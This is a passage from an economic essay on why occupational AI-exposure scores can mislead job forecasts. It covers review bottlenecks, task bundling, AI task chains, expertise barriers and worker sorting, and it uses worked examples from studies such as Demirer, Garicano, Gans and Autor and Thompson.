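| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, tasks people still do that limit the output of the whole process. Somebody has to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release, and AI sped up those steps much less.

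A job forecast depends heavily on the stage at which output is measured. If the public wanted the same number of releases as before, the industry could produce them with 77% as many developers (1 ÷ 1.3). A forecaster who measured output in commits would estimate 36%.

The estimates also suggest that the O-ring formula overstates the gains from better machines. In that formula, better machines raise output without limit, even if people do one of the tasks, because multiplying qualities fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. When the elasticity is below 1, increasing one input alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. Suppose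 that 1% more code, with no extra reviewing, raises the output of the next stage by 0.5%. With an elasticity of 0.25, an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Gains beyond that have to come from the reviewers or from software that replaces them.

A count of releases is a crude measure because a release with three new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix. The release sample includes only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI, and the data cover only public projects, not companies' internal software. The bottleneck may also be temporary. The data end in March 2026, and tools that can be trusted to review code would let more of the gain reach releases.

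### The limits of the focus effect

The focus effect occurs only if spending more time on a task improves its quality. The O-ring formula makes the strong assumption that doubling the hours doubles the quality. If quality rises only with the square root of time, then for output to rise with one, two or three tasks automated, the clerk's machine has to reach 65%, 71% or 79% of the old quality, instead of 42%, 50% or 63%. A payroll is either right or wrong, so a clerk who has already checked it twice gains nothing from a third look, but a lawyer with more time to think about a client's strategy may well do better. Gans therefore expects focus effects in medicine, management and professional services, and thinks displacement may be more direct in clerical work.

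The value of the remaining work also depends on somebody paying for the improvement. Suppose machines as good as the clerk take over three of the four tasks, and the owner is content with the books as they were. The clerk can then match the old output by spending ten hours a week on late payers, as before, and the firm needs 75% less of the clerk's time. An average exposure score would have given the same figure. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices will overstate displacement when tasks are complements, but in this example they do so only if customers want more or better output at the price, which is the subject of premise 6. Demirer and colleagues give a reason to doubt that customers do. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. They can't tell whether the extra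 apps were poor or whether users had not found them yet.

Finally, the worker has to be needed for at least one task. The model makes it possible to calculate what the clerk contributes just before that stops being true. Assume that machines do three tasks and could do the fourth at the same quality. The clerk, who now spends all 40 hours on it, does it at four times the old quality, 4q. Ignoring rent and wages, and measuring everything in multiples of the clerk's original output:

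| Machine quality | Output with the clerk on the last task | Output with no clerk | Clerk's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2q | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3q | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4q | 256 | 256 | 0 |

As the machines improve from q to 3q, the clerk becomes nine times as valuable to the firm, but over the next step all of that value disappears. If wages were included, the firm would let the clerk go somewhat earlier, as soon as the clerk's contribution fell below the salary minus the rent of a fourth machine.

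Employers also have more reason to automate the last task than any earlier one, because they save the whole salary only when no tasks are left. Imas makes this point about jobs with few tasks, which are at risk even when their scores are low. A reader commenting on his essay applied it to white-collar workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." The clerk's rising pay would not indicate that the job was about to disappear, and neither would the exposure score, which rises by 25 points for the fourth task, as it did for the first.

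## Whether a task can be separated from a job

Premise 4 is that an employer can take the exposed tasks out of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Whether that is practical depends on the cost of dividing one person's work between two people, or between a person and a machine. Exposure scores don't measure this cost.

### Why one person does several tasks

Dividing work up lets people get better at what they do all day, and an employer doesn't have to pay an accountant's wage for typing. Adam Smith thought the size of the market limited how far specialisation could go. In 1992 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the main limit is usually the cost of coordinating the specialists. *The Demand for Coordination* (Dessein and Santos, 2003) starts from this view.

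The simplest coordination cost is the time it takes to hand work to somebody else. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board. The university could hire someone at a lower wage to do it, but the lecture would have to wait while that person came in and found out what to wipe. Hand-offs are quick at a natural break in the work, such as a signed-off specification. They take much longer partway through, because the next person has to reconstruct what the last one knew. For example, a clerk who enters a customer's invoices remembers that the customer disputed one of them, and needs to know that before phoning about a late payment. If software enters the invoices, somebody has to record the dispute where the clerk will find it.

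Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives other reasons why tasks can be hard to separate from a job in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Employers often can't predict which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a bug, for example, may reveal a worse problem with the account. His co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years and still needed human agents. A senior manager there said that splitting off the routine calls would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes". Doing one task can also make a person better at another. And when several people produce one result, it is hard to tell who was responsible for a mistake. If AI drafts the accounts and a person signs them, the bank and the regulator still want someone they can hold responsible for errors.

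Employers can change all of these costs. In Dessein and Santos's model, workers adapt their own tasks to circumstances that only they can see, and they also have to coordinate with everyone else. One person who does all the tasks can do both perfectly. A firm that divides the tasks can either let workers use their judgement, which requires a lot of communication, or make them follow set rules, which requires none. Dessein and Santos conclude that the amount of discretion workers have is the main limit on specialisation.

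A company whose staff all work fixed hours can send its payroll to an outside firm and rarely need to discuss it. This is harder for a restaurant whose manager swaps shifts and forgives lateness. Strict rules about hours would let the restaurant separate payroll from the manager's other work, even with no improvement in the software.

### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, apply this reasoning to AI by modeling a job with two tasks. AI can either assist with one task while the worker still does both, or do that task on its own while a person does the other. A bundle is weak if the tasks are cheap to separate and strong if separating them is expensive.

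Suppose a clerk spends 20 hours a week entering invoices and 20 chasing late payers. An AI assistant that halves the entry time would cut the week to 30 hours. Software that enters the invoices unattended would save all 20 hours of entry, but the clerk would need time to find out what it had done before phoning late payers. If that takes three hours, the week falls to 23 hours, and the firm separates the tasks. If it takes 12 hours, the week is 32 hours, and the firm does better with the assistant. The software is equally capable in both cases, so the exposure score is the same.

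Garicano and colleagues find that in a weak bundle, AI takes over some tasks and narrows the job. Demand for workers then falls, as exposure scores suggest, only if demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that customers buy little more when the price drops. In the example, the firm needs fewer clerk hours unless its sales rise by at least 74% (40 ÷ 23 = 1.74). In a strong bundle, AI makes workers better at the job without replacing them. Garicano and colleagues conclude that bundling protects both jobs and workers' share of the revenue.

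A strong bundle prevents employers from removing a whole task from the job, but it doesn't guarantee that the number of jobs stays the same. The clerk with the assistant still needs ten fewer hours, so eight clerks could replace ten if sales don't grow and nobody uses the saved time to do the work better.

Garicano's main illustration is the contrast between accountants and bookkeeping clerks. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation, almost the same as the clerks' 98%. Yet the BLS projects that the number of accountants and auditors in the United States, now about 1.6 million, will grow by 5% through 2034 while the number of clerks falls. Garicano attributes the difference to how hard it is to separate the tasks from the job. Software can reconcile a ledger without knowing much about the client, but an accountant interprets tax law for a particular client,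 signs the audit and is legally liable for it. This explanation is reasonable, but the projections don't test it, because the economists who made them may have reasoned in much the same way.

Employment at US travel agencies is more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom, because customers could easily book without an agent. The agents who stayed moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. But it is easier to call this bundle of tasks weak now than it would have been in 1995, when a good agent knew the client's tastes, recommended the hotel and issued the ticket in one conversation.

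A forecaster needs to measure the strength of a bundle before the technology arrives. One possible starting point is the index of coordination intensity by occupation that Lee and Makridis built from O\*NET in 2023, which Demirer and colleagues cite. But the forecaster needs to know which tasks would be hard to separate from the job, and an index for a whole occupation can't show that.

### Radiologists

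In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years software would read scans better than they could. Ten years later, radiology is among the highest-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels, according to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Garicano gave in July.

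Hinton was more accurate about the software than about radiologists' jobs. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that radiologists had adopted AI enthusiastically and that their numbers were growing, even though he knew of no task at which they outperformed AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). Much of the software in hospitals performs a narrow task, such as moving a scan with a possible brain bleed to the top of the queue. A radiologist then reads the scan and signs the report.

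Garicano says the radiologist's job survived because it includes other tasks, such as talking to patients, advising surgeons and deciding hard cases. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, he said that radiologists spend only 30% of their time looking at scans, though he gave no source. If that is right, software that read every scan unattended would cut the work by 30%. Hospitals would then need 43% more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). The other tasks can therefore explain why the profession didn't disappear, but not why it grew.

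An ageing population is a likely reason for the growth. Older people need more scans, so demand would have risen even without AI. If the software makes reading scans faster, it may also have helped hospitals cope with that demand. In that case, the record hiring partly reflects a shortage that would otherwise be worse.

Regulation alone could explain why the job has survived. Health systems generally require a qualified doctor to take responsibility for the report, so a hospital could not hand the work over to software even if the software were good enough. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because Garicano counts legal responsibility among the things that make a bundle strong, but they lead to different forecasts. If radiologists still read scans because the law requires it, a change in the law could separate that task from the job within a few years. Such a change would matter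 much less if they still read scans because speaking to the patient helps them do it better.

Hospitals have already separated reading scans from the rest of a radiologist's job to some extent, without AI. Many send scans overnight to radiologists elsewhere who never meet the patient. This suggests that reading a scan doesn't always depend on the rest of the job, and that regulation and demand matter more for routine scans than the bundling of tasks does. In complicated cases, the tasks may well be hard to separate.

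Narayanan is more sceptical and concludes that thinking of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. He suspects that most people would say they couldn't be replaced by automating a list of well-defined tasks, but would find the idea plausible for other people's jobs, which they understand less well. Radiologists' task lists may leave out part of what hospitals pay them for.

### The same technology in two departments

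Premise 4 also assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. A well-known counterexample is a large American bank that began in the 1990s to process cheques from digital images as well as paper. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) compares two of the bank's departments, which had the same managers.

Downstairs, clerks processed deposits by typing in the amounts on cheques and making the totals balance. Software then took over reading many of the amounts, and the bank divided the remaining work into narrower jobs, such as typing in amounts that the software couldn't read. Upstairs, different clerks had handled different kinds of exception, such as cheques that would overdraw an account or that a customer wanted to stop. The bank combined these tasks so that one clerk could deal with all the problems on an account, and it needed clerks with more skill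 to do this.

Downstairs, clerks can read the number off one cheque without knowing about any other, so the bank could easily separate that task. Upstairs, the problems on one account are often connected, since a customer who forgets to stop a cheque may end up overdrawn. Images made the cheques easier to share, and the bank used that to bring connected tasks together. An exposure score based on what image software could do would have identified both departments as affected, but would not have shown that clerks' jobs would become narrower downstairs and broader upstairs. This was a single bank, and other managers might have chosen differently.

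### Chains of adjacent steps

AI can also do several consecutive steps of a job without anyone checking the results in between, which Demirer and colleagues call an AI chain. They describe a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If the data scientist has AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report in one request, those three steps form a chain. The data scientist checks only the report, and repeats the request if it is wrong.

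In their model, the expected human time for a chain is the time needed to check its last step, divided by the probability that AI gets every step right. Their three-step example is shown here in minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to request and check AI's work once | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time using AI for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
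| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, the total is only 15.6 minutes (4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9)), because nobody has to check the first two. AI therefore does the second step even though a person is better at it. A score that rated the steps separately would count only the third as work for AI and would miss most of the automation.

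This chain fails about three times out of four, and the model's saving depends on the generous assumption that the person checking the last step always notices. A data scientist who reads a fluent report may not see that AI used last year's data. If the firm needs to check the intermediate steps to catch such mistakes, much of the saving disappears.

The order of the steps can also make a score too high. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, AI isn't worth using, and the work takes 28 minutes by hand. If the two good steps are consecutive, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Half the steps are exposed in both cases. The February version of the paper compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over the research, slides and examples in one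 block before the class, but a tutor does similar things between questions to the student.

To test the model, they needed to know which tasks AI could do, which ones people used it for, and the order of the tasks. They took the first from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and the second from conversations with Claude. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model to put each occupation's list in order. They also used a catalogue of business processes, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups, in which practitioners had recorded the order.

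| Prediction | O\*NET occupations | Documented business processes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done with AI come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orderings | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in random orderings |
| AI is likelier to do a step if it does the one next to it | 11 percentage points likelier, or 4 to 6 when comparing similar occupations or tasks | Not tested |
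| AI does fewer steps where the exposed ones are scattered | No detectable effect (−0.01 to −0.09 standard deviations) | −0.26 to −0.35 standard deviations |

The last row shows how the share of steps done with AI changes when the exposed steps are one standard deviation more scattered, with the share of exposed steps held constant. Demirer and colleagues reported a substantial effect across occupations in February, but they no longer find one in the October version. They argue that the effect appears where somebody has recorded the order of the steps and is hard to see where a language model has guessed it. That is plausible, but the business-process data also have a weakness. Demirer and colleagues had to label those steps by matching each one to the most similar O\*NET task, which left only 4% marked as done with AI.

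The evidence for chains is therefore suggestive at best. Two adjacent tasks may both go to AI because they are similar, such as when both involve writing, and comparing similar tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Most runs are also a single step, since the average run is only 1.45 steps. The data don't show whether anyone asked Claude to do two adjacent tasks together. The clearest finding is that neighbouring tasks matter, whereas an average of separate ratings assumes they don't.

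### When jobs split and when they widen

Chains concern how a worker gets through a fixed list of tasks, but over a longer period the firm can also reassign tasks among workers. Demirer and colleagues assume that a firm pays for all the skills a job requires during every hour worked, so a broad job is expensive because most of those skills go unused at any moment. A narrow job wastes less skill but requires more hand-offs between workers.

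They illustrate this with three consecutive tasks. The first takes an hour, needs skills worth $30 an hour and has a three-hour hand-off. The second takes two hours at $10 an hour and has a half-hour hand-off, and the third takes two hours at $20 an hour. The last column shows the case where AI takes over the first task and leaves a worker with an hour of checking that needs only $10-an-hour skills.

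| Who does what | Cost before AI | Cost after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, one task each | $185 | $105 |
| One worker for tasks 1 and 2, another for task 3 | $180 | $110 |
| One worker for task 1, another for tasks 2 and 3 | $240 | $160 |
| One worker for everything | $300 | $200 |

Before AI, the firm combines the first two tasks because a worker paid $30 an hour would otherwise spend three hours explaining things to a colleague. After AI, the explaining costs only $10 an hour, so the firm splits the job.

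AI can also make jobs broader. Suppose one employee spends four hours negotiating with late payers, using skills worth $30 an hour, and then an hour and a half briefing a colleague, who does the payroll in four hours at $20 an hour. The two workers cost $245, while one worker with both sets of skills, at $50 an hour, would cost $400. If AI does the payroll and leaves half an hour of checking that needs $5 skills, two workers cost $167.50 and one costs $157.50. The negotiator now checks the payroll as well, and the payroll clerk's job is gone. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict in general whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

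*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) gives conditions under which automation splits a job or widens it. In the model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, and anyone who takes over work from someone else has to reconstruct what came before. Automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that anyone can supply its inputs and use its output. It widens a job when running the machine requires knowledge that the person in that job already has, although this result doesn't apply to the most expert job. AI can also change who does which tasks without automating any of them, by making it easier to pass on context. For example, a good automatic summary of a customer's history would make it practical for a second clerk to take over halfway through.

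Gans also finds that a strong bundle can protect the most expert job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task, as happened to the payroll clerk in the example. Garicano gives similar examples but doesn't present them as losses. A nurse practitioner with AI support may handle cases that once needed a doctor, and an entrepreneur may run a company that once needed a team. A forecaster who sees that AI only assists the entrepreneur could miss the loss of the jobs on that team.

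Economists disagree about what happens as coordination gets easier. In his July talk, Garicano said that the real threat to workers is unbundling rather than automation. As Markus' Academy summarises the argument, easier coordination would let AI take more tasks until only "shells of jobs" remained, which many more people could do for lower pay. Dessein and Santos found that easier communication often leads to less specialisation, because firms respond by giving workers more discretion, which requires broader jobs. Their 2003 paper concerns communication between people, so it may not apply if AI mainly makes it easier to explain a task to a machine, which doesn't need a job built around the task.

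### Mistakes from holding jobs fixed

Most studies assign each worker an exposure score based on the tasks in their occupation before AI. In an earlier version of his paper, Gans showed that this can give the wrong sign for the effect on wages. Suppose AI lowers the value of clerks' existing skills by 10%, but firms with the most exposed clerks also split up their jobs. The clerks then specialise in what they do best, which raises their pay by 15%. A researcher who compares exposed and unexposed clerks finds a gain of about 5% and concludes that exposure raises wages. But clerks whose employers use the same software and keep the old jobs would lose 10%. If firms merge jobs instead, the error can be in the opposite direction, so researchers can't correct it without observing how employers changed the jobs.

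Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts to read the images. The hospital might create one broad role that combines advising other doctors with supervising the AI, or it might hire a specialist for each. Gans notes that supervision, which hardly affected the old radiologist's pay, could then become central to it. His result is about wages, but headcounts raise a similar problem. If the hospital classifies the supervisor as a technician, the number of radiologists falls by more than the amount of human work does.

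### Signs of redrawn jobs

There is little direct evidence so far that AI is changing the boundaries of jobs, but some is starting to appear in freelance job postings. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, examines postings that ask for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve what AI has produced. These postings include slightly more tasks than others. They are also more likely to combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI, even when the number of tasks is similar. Their fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month.

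New combinations are to be expected when the work itself is new, since nobody could ask a freelancer to connect a chatbot to a shop's website before such chatbots existed. The higher budgets may also come from richer clients or harder projects. OpenAI's earlier research, which Chin and colleagues cite, provides stronger evidence. Among work-related ChatGPT messages that could be matched to an occupation's activities, 43.5% involved a task that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the user's own. For example, a shop manager who drafts a contract with ChatGPT has taken on part of a lawyer's work, unless the shop would otherwise have gone without a contract.

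*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which draws on 750 million Chinese job advertisements, reports that technical work increasingly appears alongside coordination, documentation and compliance. It warns that this is not evidence of redesigned jobs, because phrases about coordinating and reporting are among the most formulaic in job advertisements, and employers may just be adding more of them.

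Human resource executives say the effects of AI are more evident in combined roles and in hiring that employers avoid, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. This is closer to the example of the merged negotiator and payroll clerk. When an employer merges two partly automated jobs, the job that disappears may be in the occupation with the lower exposure score.

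## Which tasks are removed, and who can do the rest

Premise 5 is that only the number of automated tasks matters, not which ones they are. A clerk might have four equally weighted tasks: filing invoices, copying figures between ledgers, preparing the payroll, and working out why two sets of records disagree. Automating any one of them adds the same amount to the exposure score. If software takes over the filing, the employer still needs someone who can work out why records disagree. If it takes over that task instead, the employer can hire people who never learned to do it, and the clerk who spent years learning has to compete with them.

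### Expertise as a barrier to entry

Autor and Thompson model this difference in the 2025 paper their lecture slides are based on. They define expertise as the ability to do a specific task, such as checking physical stock against the accounts. Workers who have it earn more, and no one can enter an occupation without the expertise it requires.

In Autor and Thompson's model, anyone who can do a task can also do every less expert task, so an accountant could greet customers, but a receptionist couldn't necessarily audit the books. They assume that each worker must do all the tasks in the occupation that machines don't do, and suggest that the cost of splitting up the work explains this bundling. Every occupation in the model also includes some generic tasks, such as boxing light goods, that any adult can do and machines never take over.

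Who can enter an occupation therefore depends on its hardest remaining task. In the model, machines learn the easiest expert tasks first and work upwards. Until they can do an occupation's hardest task, its workers become more productive and their pay rises, but nobody new can qualify. Once machines can do that task too, anyone can enter, pay drops at once to the level of generic work, and employment jumps. Employment then shrinks slowly as workers leave for occupations that have lost their barriers more recently.

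Autor and Thompson's lecture slides compare the two cases for an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks:

| | Inexpert tasks automated | Expert tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| Average expertise of remaining tasks | Rises | Falls |
| Employment | Unchanged or falls | Rises |
| Pay | Rises | Unchanged or falls |

The top-right and bottom-left outcomes are easier to derive than the fall in employment when automation removes inexpert tasks. Removing an easy task leaves the hardest one in place, so just as many people qualify as before. In the model, employment then falls only relative to occupations that new workers are entering. In their data analysis, Autor and Thompson use the average expertise of an occupation's tasks instead of the hardest one, and on that measure removing an easy task raises the requirement. The substitution is reasonable because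 a clerk who deals with discrepancies for an hour a week can do the job with less skill than one who does it all day.

The same task can be among the more skilled parts of one job and the less skilled parts of another. Proofreading is a side task for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so proofreading software could raise the professor's pay and lower the assistant's.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

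In 1980, bookkeeping and accounting clerks and stock and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on routine work that computers would later do. Autor and Thompson estimate what happened next from census data, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
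| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Bookkeeping employment fell by 32% while pay rose by 39%. Inventory employment rose by 175% while pay fell by 13%, so the inventory clerks went from earning more than the bookkeepers to earning about a third less. (These estimates come from a different kind of source than the BLS count of 1.5 million bookkeeping jobs in 2025, so the two don't form a trend.)

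Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, attribute the contrast to which tasks the technology left to workers. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, and the clerks kept the complicated reconciliations. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and price calculations, which had required training, and left workers to count stock and fill shelves.

Online retail also created many warehouse jobs, which would have raised the number of inventory clerks even if their work had stayed as skilled as before. Autor and Thompson mention Amazon's growth and expect the trend in its warehouse jobs to change direction. If robots now take over the physical work, the remaining jobs could be scarcer, more technical and better paid.

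Accounting clerks and payroll clerks had similar pay in 1980, at the 28th and 33rd percentiles. According to the slides, removing every routine task would raise the average expertise of accounting clerks' work by about two standard deviations but lower that of payroll clerks' work by about the same amount.

### Taxi drivers and proofreaders

Taxi drivers and proofreaders also fit the pattern. Knowing the way around a city used to be the expert part of driving a taxi. Satellite navigation replaced that knowledge and left the driving itself, which most adults can do. Taxi and chauffeur employment was only 40% higher in 2000 than in 1980, and most of its growth between 1980 and 2018 came after 2000.

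Proofreaders lost the easier part of their work. Their 1977 task list included placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, which takes little expertise, and correcting or recording errors, which takes more. As the easier tasks disappeared, the average expertise required by the remaining tasks rose. Pay also rose, while employment fell.

Expertise only partly explains what happened to taxi drivers. Ride-hailing apps arrived during the same period, let people drive without a taxi licence and made rides easier to order. Navigation software helps explain why so many people could take up the work, but passengers also had to want the extra rides.

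### Measuring expertise from words

To test the framework on more than a few occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that didn't depend on pay, which was one of the things they wanted to explain. They based it on the wording of task descriptions. People who discuss a subject all day develop precise words for it. Economists, for example, use "elasticity" for an idea that would take a sentence to explain to others. A word signals expertise if it is rare and appears mostly in one field. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts for less because it appears in writing on many subjects.

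They took word frequencies from 60,000 samples of school and college texts. On the scale they used, "color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "color" is roughly a thousand times as common. They reversed the scale so that rarer words score higher, averaged the word scores in each task, and then averaged the task scores in each occupation.

The method makes obvious mistakes. The scores for "makes beds" (−10.93) and monitoring aircraft movements (4.15) seem right, but operating punchcard tabulating machines gets 11.31, probably because the words are unusual. Some executives score low because their tasks are described vaguely, as in "prepare plans". Still, the scores track pay. In 2018, an occupation with one standard deviation more expertise paid about 31 log points (36%) more. Among occupations with the same share of college graduates, the difference was 17 log points (19%).

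Autor and Thompson compared O\*NET's 2018 task lists with those in its predecessor, the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, to find which tasks had disappeared. The two sources rarely describe a task in the same words, so Autor and Thompson used an OpenAI model to convert each description into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was close enough to it. File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computers. This could equally be the same task done with new equipment, so some of the measured change is probably only a change in tools.

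### The effects on pay and employment

Autor and Thompson compared changes in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They estimated the effects of expertise and of the number of tasks, each with the other held constant. The results are changes per decade, in log points, relative to other occupations in the same broad group.

| Change in the occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8 | −5.1 |
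| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3 | +14.3 |

Higher expertise requirements raise pay and reduce employment, as the framework predicts, while adding tasks raises both. Premise 5 is wrong about the past four decades, because occupations that lost the same number of tasks fared differently depending on which tasks they lost.

But an occupation that loses tasks is subject to both effects at once, and the table implies that the number of tasks often matters more for employment. Suppose an occupation loses 10% of its tasks over a decade. If the lost tasks were inexpert and average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations, employment falls by about 19 log points. If they were expert and average expertise falls by the same amount, employment still falls by about 9 log points. Average expertise would have to fall by about 0.28 standard deviations to offset the lost tasks. The prediction that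 employment rises when expert tasks are removed covers only the effect of expertise, so a forecaster who used it without subtracting the effect of having fewer tasks would be too optimistic.

The estimates are also averages, and occupations vary widely around them. On its own, the change in expertise explains about 4% of the differences between occupations in pay growth and 2% of those in employment growth, so it can only slightly improve a prediction for a single occupation.

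Pay, employment and task lists could have changed for some other reason, such as a shift in what customers wanted. To reduce this problem, Autor and Thompson used the fact that computers mainly replaced routine tasks. Routine tasks made up 66% of the tasks removed and 17% of those added. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would change if it lost every routine task on its 1977 list, whether or not it later lost them. Where the predicted change was one standard deviation higher, pay grew 5.3 log points more per decade.

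The corresponding result for employment is fragile. It was close to zero until Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators, and then it became a fall of 16 log points per decade. They left these out because they conflict with the assumption that every occupation keeps some tasks machines can't do. That is a fair reason for testing the model, but anyone forecasting job loss especially needs to know about occupations like these. The test also excludes typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because their 1977 tasks were all routine and no tasks would have remained to average.

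### Winners and losers in the same occupation

Workers with the same job title can also be good at different parts of the job. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, replace the single hierarchy with a separate skill level for each worker in each of 38 kinds of task. They grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into these kinds and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each. One kind takes up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations.

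Nobody observes these skills directly, so Freund and Mann infer them from pay and job histories in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, a long-running US survey. Suppose software engineers only write code, while economists write both code and prose. If someone has worked as both, the researchers can infer how well they code from their engineering wage, and then how well they write from their wage as an economist. They can also learn from job choices, because someone who has only ever been an economist probably wasn't good enough at coding to earn more as an engineer.

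In the model, workers choose the occupation that suits their skills and must do all of its tasks. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend proportionately more time on the others. Freund and Mann used the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to decide which tasks language models would automate, mostly those that involve processing information and records.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this affects pay. An office job is half processing records and half dealing with customers, and each worker earns the average of what their time is worth in the two tasks.

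| Worker | Value per hour, records | Value per hour, customers | Pay in this job before | Pay elsewhere | Pay after software does the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $30 | $20 | $25 | $22 | $22, in another job |
| Ben | $20 | $30 | $25 | $22 | $30 |
| Carl | $10 | $35 | $22.50 (works elsewhere) | $24 | $35, in this job |

Ana leaves the occupation and takes a 12% pay cut, Ben stays and gains 20%, and Carl moves in and gains 46%. Average pay in the occupation rises from $25 to $32.50, although one of the two original workers is worse off. Freund and Mann find the same pattern in their full model. Office and administrative workers who excel at processing information leave and lose pay, those who excel at customer contact and coordination stay and gain, and people who switch in gain the most. Average pay rises in the most exposed occupations largely because the mix of workers changes.

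In the same model, industrial robots shifted workers between occupations less than language models did. People's ability to process information varies more than their ability to do the tasks robots took over, so an occupational average predicts the effect of language models on an individual worker less well than it predicts the effect of robots.

These are projections, and Freund and Mann's model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so newcomers like Carl can't push down pay for everyone else. That effect is central to Autor and Thompson's framework, in which Ben might gain much less. Freund and Mann designed their model to isolate what happens when jobs change, so it doesn't predict how many jobs will remain.

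### How many more people could qualify

Autor and Thompson's estimates concern tasks that disappeared, but AI can also lower the barrier to an occupation by making its remaining tasks easier. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) tried to measure both effects in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*. They asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, how much expertise each of 19,265 O\*NET tasks requires with and without a capable AI assistant, and converted the answers into months of training. They removed from the calculation the 21% of tasks that the model classified as ones AI could do almost entirely.

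With an AI assistant, the share of tasks that need high expertise, the second-highest of five levels, fell from 30% to 8%. Hosseini and Lichtinger calculated how many more workers would qualify for each occupation, measuring workers' expertise by the training their current occupations require. About half of US workers are in occupations that require more than 4.4 months of training, so an occupation whose requirement fell to 4.4 months would be open to half the workforce. On average, AI increased the share of the workforce that could do an occupation by 11 percentage points.

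An occupation's exposure score, the share of its tasks that AI could automate, explains only 7% of the variation in how many more people would qualify for the job. Aerospace engineers and postsecondary teaching assistants have similar scores, but the pool of potential teaching assistants grows by almost 30 percentage points, while the pool of potential aerospace engineers hardly grows. AI takes over some of the assistants' most expert work, such as grading, but mainly documentation and record keeping for the engineers. Few workers are also close to an engineer's level of training, so even a large reduction in the requirement lets in few people.

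Whether more potential entrants lower pay depends on how much AI also raises output per worker. Hosseini and Lichtinger approximate the result as

change in pay ≈ [(σ − 1) × productivity gain − new entrants] ÷ (σ + ε)

where new entrants are a share of the occupation's current workforce, σ measures how readily customers switch to an occupation's output when it gets cheaper, and ε measures how strongly the number of people willing to do the work responds to pay. Suppose σ is 2, ε is 1 and AI raises productivity by 17%, roughly their average estimate. If new entrants equal 10% of the workforce, pay rises by about 2%. If they equal 30%, it falls by about 4%. Employment grows in both cases, by 12% and 26%.

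In the full model, productivity gains favour high-paid occupations and widen the pay gap between occupations. Lower barriers narrow the gap, but by less. The narrowing is also slow because people have to retrain, and about 80% of it happens within nine years.

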